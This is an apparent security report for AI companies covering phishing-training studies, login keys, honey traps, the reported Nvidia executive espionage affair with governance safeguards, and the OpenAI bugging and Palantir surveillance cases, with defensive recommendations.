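Companies commonly train staff to spot phishing by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this practice. Over eight months, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation, sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page after clicking.

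Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Which email people received made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. There was no significant relationship between how recently people had completed their compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

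This is partly because few people read the lessons. More than a third of the training sessions ended immediately, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later. The lesson may have helped, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to check links. The study covers one hospital organisation and counts clicks rather than stolen passwords, so the exact figures may not hold for an AI company.

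Earlier studies had similar results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more vulnerable. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), concluded that training works as a periodic reminder that phishing exists, and that its content hardly matters. People mostly know what phishing is, but they click because they are busy and thinking about something else.

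Simple arithmetic suggests that training can do little against a determined group. Suppose the group writes to ten employees, about as many as in the 2024 campaign, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, as in the German study. The chance that at least one clicks is about 65%. If training makes each employee a tenth less likely to click, roughly the relative improvement at the hospital, that chance falls to about 61%. Occasional short reminders take little effort and are still worth sending, but a company should plan for somebody to click.

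### Defences that do not depend on attention

Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money may do better with technical measures, in particular hardware login keys and password managers. A login key is a small device that holds a separate secret for each website where its owner has registered it. When the employee logs in, the browser sends the key the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the key responds only if it holds a secret for that address. Even a perfect copy of a login page has a different address, so the key gives it nothing that would work on the real site, whether or not the employee notices the fake.

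Codes sent by text message lack this protection, because an employee fooled by a fake page will type the code into it, and the attacker can use it on the real site within seconds. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct site gives similar but weaker protection, because a hurried employee can still copy the password across by hand. A company that buys login keys should switch off the older methods for important systems, or attackers will ask for those instead. It also has to pay for spare keys and replace lost ones.

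SweetSpecter's attachment did not ask for a password, so a login key would not have stopped it. Czybik and colleagues recommend protecting against malicious files by allowing only approved programs to run and opening risky files in an isolated environment. An AI company could have staff handle complaints from the public on machines that cannot reach its research systems. Researchers who receive a support request could forward it unopened to those staff.

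Attackers may also get past a security key by phoning the IT help desk, posing as an employee who has lost theirs and asking for a new one. AI software can imitate a voice from a recording, and many researchers have given talks that anyone can download. Help desk staff should therefore end the call and ring the employee back on the number in the company's records, rather than rely on how the caller sounds. For the most sensitive accounts, they should hand over the new key in person. Calling back also protects an assistant who gets an urgent call, apparently from the chief executive, about a payment or a document. These checks sometimes leave a genuine employee locked out for an hour, and senior people must accept that without complaint if they want junior staff to follow the rule.

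### Honey traps in Silicon Valley

These technical measures don't help much when a romantic partner asks for information or access. In October 2025, news reports described foreign spies targeting people in Silicon Valley with honey traps, which are romantic or sexual relationships meant to gain information, access or influence. The reports are based largely on interviews with consultants and former officials.

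A former counterintelligence officer may have seen classified cases, and a consultant may hear from companies that would not speak publicly. But an outsider cannot check a case without names, dates or documents. Several interviewees may also be repeating the same story, and a consultant who advises companies on espionage gets more work when they are worried. The reports make it plausible that honey traps happen in the industry, but we can't use them to estimate how often or to say that the number is growing.

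"Honey trap" also covers very different events. An attractive stranger who sends a message on LinkedIn may be a fraudster after money, or a recruiter of the kind the Five Eyes describe. The Canadian guidance lists an attractive profile picture among the typical signs of such a recruiter. A real relationship with a foreign citizen usually has nothing to do with spying, and a partner who asks nosy questions about work may be curious or hoping to start a company. Any of these would be a spy's honey trap only if it were linked to an intelligence service or another sponsor, and that link is the hardest part to prove. Published suspicions about a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive have not established such a link.

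The strongest evidence linking a romantic partner to a sponsor would be a guilty plea or a conviction after a contested trial, particularly if the court record contained messages between the partner and a handler, payments, or instructions about whom to meet. An indictment would be weaker because it contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove, but the defendant could dispute its details. A company's published account of an incident would also help if it showed which files the partner reached and how investigators traced the partner to a sponsor. To judge how common the problem is, researchers would need a count of insider cases that records how each one began. The five stages in the Five Eyes bulletin do not include romance, which suggests that a company with limited time should deal with paid consulting first.

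A ban on relationships with citizens of particular countries would have the same faults as screening applicants by nationality, and anyone who broke it would have a secret that an outsider could use against them. The company can instead forbid staff from letting anyone outside the company, including a spouse, use a work laptop, read unpublished documents or sit in on confidential calls. If a partner keeps asking for these things, the employee should be able to discuss it with someone in confidence. The partner may also be under pressure, for example from officials who have visited relatives at home, and both may need help.

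### What to do after an approach

An employee should not have to decide whether an approach is recruitment, phishing, romance or nothing at all. The same short procedure works for all of them, and it should fit on one page:

1. Stop. Do not reply, open anything or send anything more, and do not play along to find out who it is. If you have already opened a file, disconnect the computer from the network and leave it switched on.
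2. Keep the messages. Take pictures of any that might disappear, and save the profile, the phone number and any payment details. Do not delete things out of embarrassment.
3. Report it the same day to the security team, using a number from the company's own directory. Include approaches through personal accounts and to members of your family. If somebody is in danger, call the police first.
4. Expect no penalty for reporting, even if you clicked, replied or said too much.

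The security team should answer a report the same day, quickly check whether other staff received similar messages, and warn them. If the team never replies, it will soon receive fewer reports. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports helped a large company detect new phishing campaigns fast, that handling the reports took an acceptable amount of work, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. A report made in the first few minutes can protect colleagues who would otherwise have clicked later.

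Companies are most likely to go wrong on the promise of no penalty. It has to cover someone who has already written two paid reports without permission, because people often realise what is happening only at that stage. If employees are likely to be dismissed for coming forward, their safest course is to say nothing, and the recruiter can then threaten to reveal what they have hidden. The company should also state the limits of the promise beforehand. It can promise not to punish a report or an honest mistake, but it cannot excuse someone who knowingly sold secrets, and it cannot stop a prosecutor. An employee who fears having broken the law should be able to get independent legal advice, at the company's expense, before giving a full account.

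## Protecting senior decision-makers from targeted influence

If an engineer starts taking secret payments from a consultant, a manager may notice, and the security team can cut off the engineer's access. Doing the same to a chief executive is much harder, because the managers and the security team work for them. Nvidia, whose chips run many of the leading AI models, faced this problem publicly in late 2026.

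### How seniority changes the risk

In some ways, executives are better protected than other staff. Assistants read their messages, lawyers check their contracts, and bodyguards may travel with them. But these people mostly keep strangers away, and someone the executive introduces as a friend or valued customer will get past all of them.

Executives also know about more of the company than almost anyone else. An outsider who wants to know which projects are late, which customers are unhappy or what terms the company would accept in a negotiation would therefore prefer to approach the chief executive. A researcher would be a better source for the details of a training method, since few chief executives know them.

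Conferences publish their speaker lists months ahead, so it is easy to find out where an executive will be. Executives also meet outsiders as part of their job. An engineer might wonder why the head of a foreign company keeps sending dinner invitations, but an executive gets such invitations all the time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one business contact in a thousand has a hidden sponsor. An engineer who meets 20 new people a year then has about a 2% chance of meeting at least one, and an executive who meets 500 has about a 39% chance.

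An executive can order staff to skip a security check that an engineer would need permission to skip. There is often a good reason, such as a customer who needs a delivery before the end of the quarter. The staff may have doubts, but the executive decides their pay and promotion, and few people want to tell their boss that they are worried about one of the boss's friends.

Long success in business doesn't teach anyone to notice an intelligence operation or make them immune to manipulation. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia 33 years ago, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had been devoted to engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The explanation suits him, but it is plausible. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was less sympathetic, and told him, "Success does not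 immunize you from responsibility" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Stealing a secret and shaping a decision

An outsider who gets close to an executive may want a secret, such as the design of next year's chip. Or they may want to influence a decision, such as whether to sell scarce chips to a certain customer, argue for looser export rules, accept a partner, or release a model.

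Influence on an executive is harder to detect than theft, which often leaves traces such as a log of who opened a file. A decision that an outsider has shaped looks like any other, and the executive may sincerely believe in it. The outsider can shape it without changing the executive's mind, for example by supplying arguments for something the executive already wanted to do, or by asking for a little patience with a customer whose paperwork is late. To prove influence, an investigator would have to know what the executive would have decided otherwise, which nobody can observe. The best available evidence is usually a record of who asked for the decision, who objected and what reasons the executive gave at the time.

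According to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026), *The New York Times* reported that the alleged operation against Nvidia sought information about American AI chips and possibly also aimed to get Nvidia to push for greater Chinese access to advanced technology.

### The Nvidia case

The woman at the centre of the case is Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang. Corporate records cited by *The Wall Street Journal* show that she became managing director of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in March 2023. Megaspeed joined an Nvidia partnership programme that November. She had resigned as a director by then, but reportedly remained one of the company's leaders. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025.

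People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that the two met at an Nvidia event in California in early 2024. Photographs show them together in Taipei that June. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) cites reports that Kang Wei, described as her husband, had known Huang for a decade and introduced them. It is still unclear when the relationship became romantic, which matters for any claim about what it influenced.

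Megaspeed bought a very large amount of Nvidia equipment. Reuters' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026) cites internal documents that record $13.3 billion in contracts in 2024 and 2025 for hardware that American rules barred from export to China, including transactions with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In late 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was helping China get restricted chips. An official who visited one of its data centres in Malaysia reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Megaspeed may have planned to send the equipment elsewhere, or the building may only have been behind schedule. Megaspeed has denied smuggling, and the investigation has not produced a public finding against it.

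The spying allegation comes from unnamed officials and other people who know of the intelligence. The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) cites several of them as saying that she was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that Kang had worked with the same agency. American agencies had her under electronic surveillance, and Jensen Huang appeared in the intercepted communications. According to Ma, the newspaper had earlier reported that the surveillance showed her passing information to China.

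These reports do not establish what she passed on or whether any of it came from him. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had affair with Chinese spy*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*, adds that it is unclear whether the ministry recruited her before she joined Megaspeed or only after she had a business relationship with him. If it recruited her before she joined, she may have sought him out as a target. If it recruited her later, the ministry may have noticed a useful friendship that already existed, and no check at their first meeting could have found anything.

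The story became public on 29 October 2026. *The New York Times* reports that Jensen Huang at first described their contact as normal dealings with a business customer. On 8 November, he admitted in a message to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The message did not settle whether Alice Huang was a spy. The next day, China's foreign ministry rejected the allegation as "entirely baseless vilification and smearing", according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026).

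Nvidia's board announced an investigation by independent directors on the same day as his admission. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. The investigation was only beginning, so the directors were telling investors what they knew so far, not concluding that nothing had leaked.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. *The New York Times* links his departure to a further report that he had had an affair with a subordinate, so the resignation is not evidence that the spying allegation was true.

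Jensen Huang returned 11 days later. Nvidia announced on 23 November that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him and was satisfied with his candour. Based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", the board was also confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The directors' investigation would continue. President Trump had called for the reinstatement. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had found no sign that Huang had broken the law.

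That assurance deserves some weight, since the government can see intelligence that the public cannot. But the president was not a neutral judge. Reuters calculates from his financial disclosures that he owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock. Officials also told *The New York Times* that advisers had warned him at least twice about Alice Huang's links before the story broke, and that he had played down the concern.

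Responding to questions from Congress, Jensen Huang wrote to two House committees on 1 December that he did "not believe" he had ever provided sensitive or confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells Congress he never gave secrets* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate more firmly, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." Both statements are his own account. He also denied having believed that she was a spy, and said he had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about her (a formal US government warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone). *The New York Times* also reports that officials never gave him one.

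Jensen Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He believed that it happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. On the same day, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, but the statement did not cover Alice Huang or Megaspeed.

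Other companies' boards can learn most from what the chief executive said about disclosure. "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company," he told a senator, and he said the directors had not asked him directly until recently. This would have been a serious problem even if Alice Huang had never spoken to an intelligence officer. He was close to someone who had led a large customer that was under investigation for smuggling his company's products, and he had not told the directors who were supposed to supervise him.

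### Whether the relationship changed his views

Jensen Huang has argued that American companies should be allowed to compete in China, because otherwise Chinese customers will switch to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Critics suspect that Alice Huang encouraged this view. Comparing his position before and after they met would help test that suspicion.

Nvidia's business interest in China is older than the relationship. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia designed less powerful ones that complied with the rules and kept selling to Chinese customers. That was more than a year before the reported meeting in California. It shows what the company wanted, but a dated speech in which he made the same arguments himself would be stronger evidence.

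He did lobby more intensely later. Mollman cites reporting that he seldom visited Washington before 2025 and largely stayed out of politics. That year, he successfully lobbied the Trump administration to loosen some of the restrictions. By then he knew Alice Huang, but a new administration had also taken office, and its decisions would affect billions of dollars of his sales. Mollman notes that the timing alone does not show that she influenced him.

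The lobbying is only weak evidence of outside influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chief executive with Nvidia's interests would lobby for sales to China 90% of the time without outside influence and 95% of the time with it. Someone who thought influence was 20% likely before seeing the lobbying should raise that to only about 21% afterward. A position against the company's interests would be much stronger evidence, because commercial interest would not explain it.

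He has kept to his main position since the affair became public. In his Senate statement he said that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and at the hearing he again defended selling older chips abroad where the government allows it. This is only mild evidence that the view is his own, since people who have been persuaded of something usually go on believing it after the persuader has gone. On 30 November, Nvidia tightened its export controls, requiring some overseas cloud customers to track the location of its most powerful chips. But Congress was demanding answers by then, so the change is weak evidence about anyone's earlier influence.

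The directors' committee would have a better chance of finding out whether he intervened on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed joined the partnership programme before the reported first meeting, which counts against the idea that the relationship helped it join. Its multibillion-dollar purchases began around June 2024, when the two appeared together in Taipei. Emails and approval records could show whether he asked anyone to speed up an order or overruled staff who had doubts. If he did neither, the relationship may have had no effect on sales.

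Experiments are a poor basis for estimating how far a trusted companion could move an executive's views in a case like this. The phishing studies described earlier suggest that knowing something about a person makes deception easier, but they involved a quick click on a message from a stranger. An executive's opinion on export policy develops over years of conversation with colleagues, customers and officials. Researchers cannot test a companion's influence on it directly, because they cannot randomly assign chief executives to secret relationships.

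### Taking over an executive's account

An outsider can exploit an executive's influence quickly, without first building a relationship, by taking over the executive's social media account. A fraudster might use the account to advertise a worthless cryptocurrency, and a market manipulator might use it to announce a fake deal. Followers have good reason to believe these posts because they come from the executive's real account.

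News about one person can sharply move a company's share price. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8% after Jensen Huang admitted the affair, a loss of around $300 billion in market value, according to AFP. A false post that caused even a tiny fraction of that movement could make someone rich, even if the company deleted it within the hour.

The remedies for hijacked executive accounts are inexpensive. Executives should protect their personal accounts with the same hardware login keys as their work accounts, and remove old apps and phone numbers that someone could use to gain access. The company should keep a list of these accounts and have someone on duty who can publicly contradict a false post within minutes, through a channel that doesn't depend on the stolen account. Staff should never treat a private message from an executive's social media account as an instruction.

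### Safeguards that apply to the people at the top

At least once a year, a company should ask its most senior people to declare their outside investments, paid roles and close personal relationships with anyone at a customer, supplier, competitor, investor or government body that the company deals with. They should declare a new relationship when it begins. The declaration should go to a lawyer who works for the independent directors, because an executive's subordinates can't be expected to challenge it. Assistants and chiefs of staff should complete one too, since they control their bosses' diaries and often read the same documents.

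If Nvidia had asked a direct question, no one could later have said that nobody asked. *The New York Times*, as cited by Mollman, reports that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce Department investigators about the Megaspeed case in August 2025. If so, the company's top lawyer knew by then that the government was investigating an important customer. With a declaration on file, the directors' lawyer might also have known that the chief executive was close to a person who had led that customer, more than a year before a newspaper pointed it out.

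Some executives will lie on the form, especially about an affair. They are less likely to lie if telling the truth usually has only minor consequences. An executive who declares a relationship with a customer's director should normally only have to hand decisions about that customer to a colleague. The company can reserve dismissal for people who conceal a conflict of interest or abuse their position. A false answer to a clear question also gives the company's directors firmer grounds for action than a failure to volunteer information.

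The most important exceptions should need approval from at least two people, however senior the first is. These could include waiving checks on a customer, letting an outsider see unreleased research, or publishing model weights. The second person should read the request, learn who first suggested it, and hear directly from the staff who have doubts, because someone who hears only the executive's arguments may well repeat the executive's mistake.

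The second person must be able to refuse without risking their career. An independent director or a compliance chief whom the board appoints is a better choice than a deputy whose bonus depends on the chief executive. The company should count how often this person rejects or changes a request. If they approve a hundred requests in a row unchanged, the second signature is probably a formality. The rule also slows decisions, so it should cover perhaps a few dozen a year, and the second person should answer urgent requests within a day.

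Security staff need a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Nvidia has gone some way towards this by setting up a committee of independent directors, with its own legal counsel, to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. The company's new chief compliance officer will also report to a board committee. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that he was "elevating" the chief security officer to report directly to him. Although this should help the security team get money and attention for ordinary problems, it does not help a security chief who is worried about the chief executive.

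Such a security chief should therefore meet the independent directors every few months without any executives in the room. The meetings should happen even when there is nothing to discuss, because requesting a special meeting amounts to making an accusation. The directors should also have to approve any decision to dismiss the security chief or cut the chief's pay.

Even an independent board can find it hard to act against someone the company seems unable to do without. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that days before the vote, the chair had told investors the board did not intend to bring Huang back. In the meantime, the shares had fallen sharply and many technology founders had campaigned for his return. The shares rose by about 34% on the day his reinstatement was announced. The board may have made the right decision, but it acted before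 finishing its investigation and under pressure that few directors could have ignored. Succession planning is therefore part of security, because a board with a credible successor ready has more freedom to suspend a chief executive while it finds out what happened.

Boards should not count on the government to warn them. Officials may hold back because a warning would reveal how they are watching a suspect, or because they aren't yet sure what the contacts mean. The company can ask for a briefing before an executive makes a sensitive trip or enters a large deal. It should also decide in advance who will receive a warning that concerns the chief executive, because if the only contact is the chief executive's own office, nobody else may hear of it.

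Finally, executives should follow every rule that applies to other staff, including those on login keys, work devices and paid outside advice. They forget rules and make careless mistakes like everyone else, for instance by putting confidential text into a public chatbot. An assistant whose boss is exempt from the device policy will also find it harder to insist that others follow it. If an executive needs an exception, somebody should record it and report it to the directors.

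### Privacy

Many people will object that an employer has no business knowing whom its executives sleep with. A register of relationships would also be very useful to a blackmailer who stole it. It could endanger anyone whose relationship is illegal in a country where their family lives. Partners have a right to privacy too, and they never agreed to work for the company.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told Jensen Huang's hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with". A company likewise needs to know whether someone close to an executive has an interest in its decisions, not whether they are lovers, old friends or cousins. The form can call all of these a "close personal relationship" and ask only for the person's name and organisation. An executive whose partner teaches at a primary school would have nothing to declare, even if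 the partner were Chinese, because the form should not ask about nationality.

Executives should also declare relationships with subordinates on the form, because they have power over the subordinate's career and because an outsider could use a secret relationship against either person. The company should take particular care that a declaration doesn't harm the subordinate, for example by taking the executive out of the reporting line instead of removing the subordinate from their job.

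The directors' lawyer can keep the declarations outside the company's ordinary computer systems, show them only to people who must act on them, and destroy them some time after the executive leaves. The company should not search private phones or have partners followed to check the declarations. It will miss some false ones as a result, but routine surveillance of executives' private lives would create a far more damaging collection of secrets, and good candidates would refuse the job.

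Declaring a relationship can protect the executive, because an outsider who threatens to tell the board has much less power if the board's lawyer already knows. The outsider could still threaten to tell the executive's family, but the executive could call someone who already knew about the relationship and had not fired them for it.

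## Protecting meetings, screens and movements from surveillance

Someone can find out what a company is doing by hiding a microphone in a meeting room, photographing a laptop screen in a café or following an employee home, without befriending, recruiting or deceiving its staff. In autumn 2026, federal prosecutors in San Francisco brought two cases that together involve all of these methods. One defendant is an engineer accused of bugging his employer, OpenAI, and the other is a Russian accused of spying on the staff of a defence technology company. Both have pleaded not guilty, and neither has yet stood trial.

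### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against him. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September.

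According to the complaint, people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, business deals and the company's dealings with government. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings. An FBI agent stated in the sworn affidavit behind the complaint that only executives and their assistants could book the room (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

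The affidavit alleges that several weeks earlier, Alfozan had asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. He also asked about building addresses and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI also relies on chatbot prompts about building a recorder from an account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged.

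OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the 28th. After the recorder was found, the company worked with the FBI and put a camera in the room. The camera allegedly filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder.

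The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and his trial will start on 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

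Nobody has shown that the recorder behind the television captured a conversation. Gioino reports that OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any of the files on the recorder's memory card. Because the charge also covers an attempt, prosecutors may not need to prove that the recorder worked.

### The other recordings

In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

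If prosecutors have dated the recordings correctly, the earlier ones can't have come from the recorder behind the television, which somebody installed only at the end of the month. Alfozan might have used another hidden device or recorded meetings he attended himself. The difference matters in court because US federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, although California law usually requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. It also matters to security teams, because a better lock on the executive room would not have stopped him from recording a meeting he was invited to.

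His lawyer, David Rizk, argued that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete. Both sides' statements could be true, because someone can have a recording that mentions a trade secret without prosecutors being able to prove that he meant to steal it. OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data, but that does not rule out the loss of plans that people discussed aloud.

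### Evidence of a Saudi link

Prosecutors have described several connections between Alfozan and the Saudi state, including frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the royal family. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors also say that the Saudi government paid for his wife's and baby's original tickets and that, after a cancellation, a member of the Saudi military booked them on another flight. The defence says that the man who booked the flight is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount, an offer the judge compared to a blank cheque.

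If all of this is true, Alfozan had well-connected friends or relatives and Saudi officials were willing to help him and his family, but that doesn't show that any official asked him to record a meeting. The connections also shouldn't count as separate evidence, because a man with influential in-laws might well receive help with flights, a prince's friendship and generous support from a consulate. As with a suspected honey trap, instructions or payment from a sponsor would be much closer to proof.

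On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, after earlier ordering him held as a flight risk. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would return for trial, so the ruling does not clear him. Prosecutors could still bring further charges if they find more evidence.

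Public statements about the case have gone further than the charge. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Other companies should plan for an ordinary employee getting into a room he has no right to enter, which is what prosecutors allege in the complaint. They would need the same precautions whether the employee was working for a government, hoping to start a business or curious about his bosses.

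### The surveillance of Palantir's staff

On 17 November, a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian who allegedly watched a company's employees. The charging papers do not name the company, but several news organisations have identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software the Pentagon and Ukraine use, according to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026).

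Investigators say that D'iu's handlers recruited him through the messaging app Telegram, told him he was working for "the Motherland" and paid him $15,000 in cash on three occasions. He allegedly photographed laptop screens at the outdoor tables of two cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto (Martin, 2026, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*). He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to "collect data from any Company employees in range". The court filings do not make clear whether they collected any.

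The assignments later moved from cafés to people's homes, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*. FBI agents found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes, and profiles of at least three employees, including an executive. The profiles covered each person's relatives, education, career, and perceived strengths and weaknesses. Martin adds that the handlers told D'iu to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there.

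On 3 September, D'iu allegedly followed a company employee for nearly 30 miles as she drove from the office towards San Francisco. She took back roads, made irregular turns and pulled into a supermarket car park, but he stayed behind her, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026). She called the emergency number, and the operator directed her to a police station. He stopped following her after she reached an officer. When the police later contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

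Prosecutors say he then changed his car and phone number and left for Nevada, but returned to the area weeks later to continue his assignments. Authorities arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the pursuit. He faces charges of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, conspiracy to do so, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. He pleaded not guilty on 24 November and is due back in court on 17 December, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (*Россиянин Дью отверг все предъявленные ему обвинения в американском суде*, 2026).

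The accusation of state involvement is part of the formal charges here, unlike in Alfozan's case, but no court has tested it yet.

### Surveillance as intimidation

A photograph of a laptop screen may reveal a secret. An outsider can use a list of somebody's relatives and weaknesses to decide whom to recruit, what to offer them, or how to threaten them. An address and a daily routine are also useful to someone who only wants to frighten an employee.

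Prosecutors describe the Palantir case partly as intimidation. The US attorney in San Francisco called it an operation to "target and harass" employees because their company was helping Ukraine, and another senior official called the alleged conduct "an unacceptable attempt at intimidation", according to Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. Some details fit secret information-gathering better. Intimidation works only if the victim notices, whereas a man who poses as a delivery driver and invents a story for the police presumably wants to hide what he is doing. D'iu allegedly kept following the woman long after she had noticed him, which could have been deliberate or incompetent. The FBI says that Russian intelligence increasingly uses criminals and other "disposable agents", and such people may be clumsy.

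The pursuit was frightening whatever its purpose, and police said the woman was in emotional distress. Employees who go through something similar might resign, refuse to work on a government contract or move house, and colleagues who hear about it might do the same. These reactions could cost a company more than the theft of a document. D'iu's alleged pay was $45,000, probably less than the cost of replacing one experienced AI researcher.

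There may also be a physical danger. In September 2026, the Justice Department charged Russian operatives with plotting attacks, including in the United States (Lucas 2026, *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US*). D'iu faces no such charge. But a company that discovers a stranger collecting its employees' addresses can't yet know whether he wants to recruit, scare or hurt them, so it has to take the risk of physical harm seriously.

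### Rooms, calendars and phones

OpenAI's rule about who could book the executive room did not keep the recorder out. A company can hold its most sensitive meetings in a separate area that only named people can open with their badges. A working lock would probably have stopped someone without access from installing the recorder or coming back to check on it. It would not stop cleaners, technicians or guests, who may have good reason to be inside, or an employee who slips in behind a colleague. Staff should accompany visitors and repair workers there. If someone still plants a device, investigators can use the badge records to narrow down whom to question.

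Somebody should also check the room before each highly sensitive meeting. This can take only a few minutes if the room is plain and the checker has photographs of everything that belongs in it, including the back of the television and the sockets under the table. Checks at fixed intervals are less useful, because somebody could install a recorder just after a weekly check and record several meetings before the next one.

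A radio scan can miss a recorder that stores sound instead of transmitting it, so a visual check is still necessary. Blocking unused USB ports would have left the alleged device with nowhere to plug in, although a battery-powered recorder could have been hidden elsewhere. A visual check may also miss a device inside an object that belongs in the room. For the few meetings where a leak would do the most damage, the company can either hire specialists to take the equipment apart or meet in a room with no screen.

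A corridor camera facing the door would have recorded who went in on 28 September. The existing footage was weaker evidence, because an engineer can have many innocent reasons to be near a meeting room in his own office. A camera inside the room would see more, but it could also film documents and screens, and an intruder who got into the camera system could spy on the room more effectively than with the bug behind the television. Cameras also don't prevent anything unless somebody watches the footage or the system warns of an unexpected entry.

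If staff find a device, they should leave it where it is, say nothing in the room and call the security team from somewhere else. The team can move the next meeting on an ordinary pretext, such as a broken screen, and involve the police. If an OpenAI employee had pulled out the recorder and told the whole company, nobody would have come back to look for it, and OpenAI would have learned much less.

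These measures would not have prevented the recordings that Alfozan allegedly had from earlier in September, if he made them in meetings he was allowed to attend. To make such recordings harder, the company could ask everyone to leave phones, watches and laptops outside. Staff might accept this for a monthly discussion of unreleased models but not for every team meeting, because they need to take notes and their families need to reach them. It also relies on honesty, because someone could hide a small recorder in a pocket and few employees would accept a body search. It is often simpler to invite only the people who need to be there, which reduces the number who could record the meeting.

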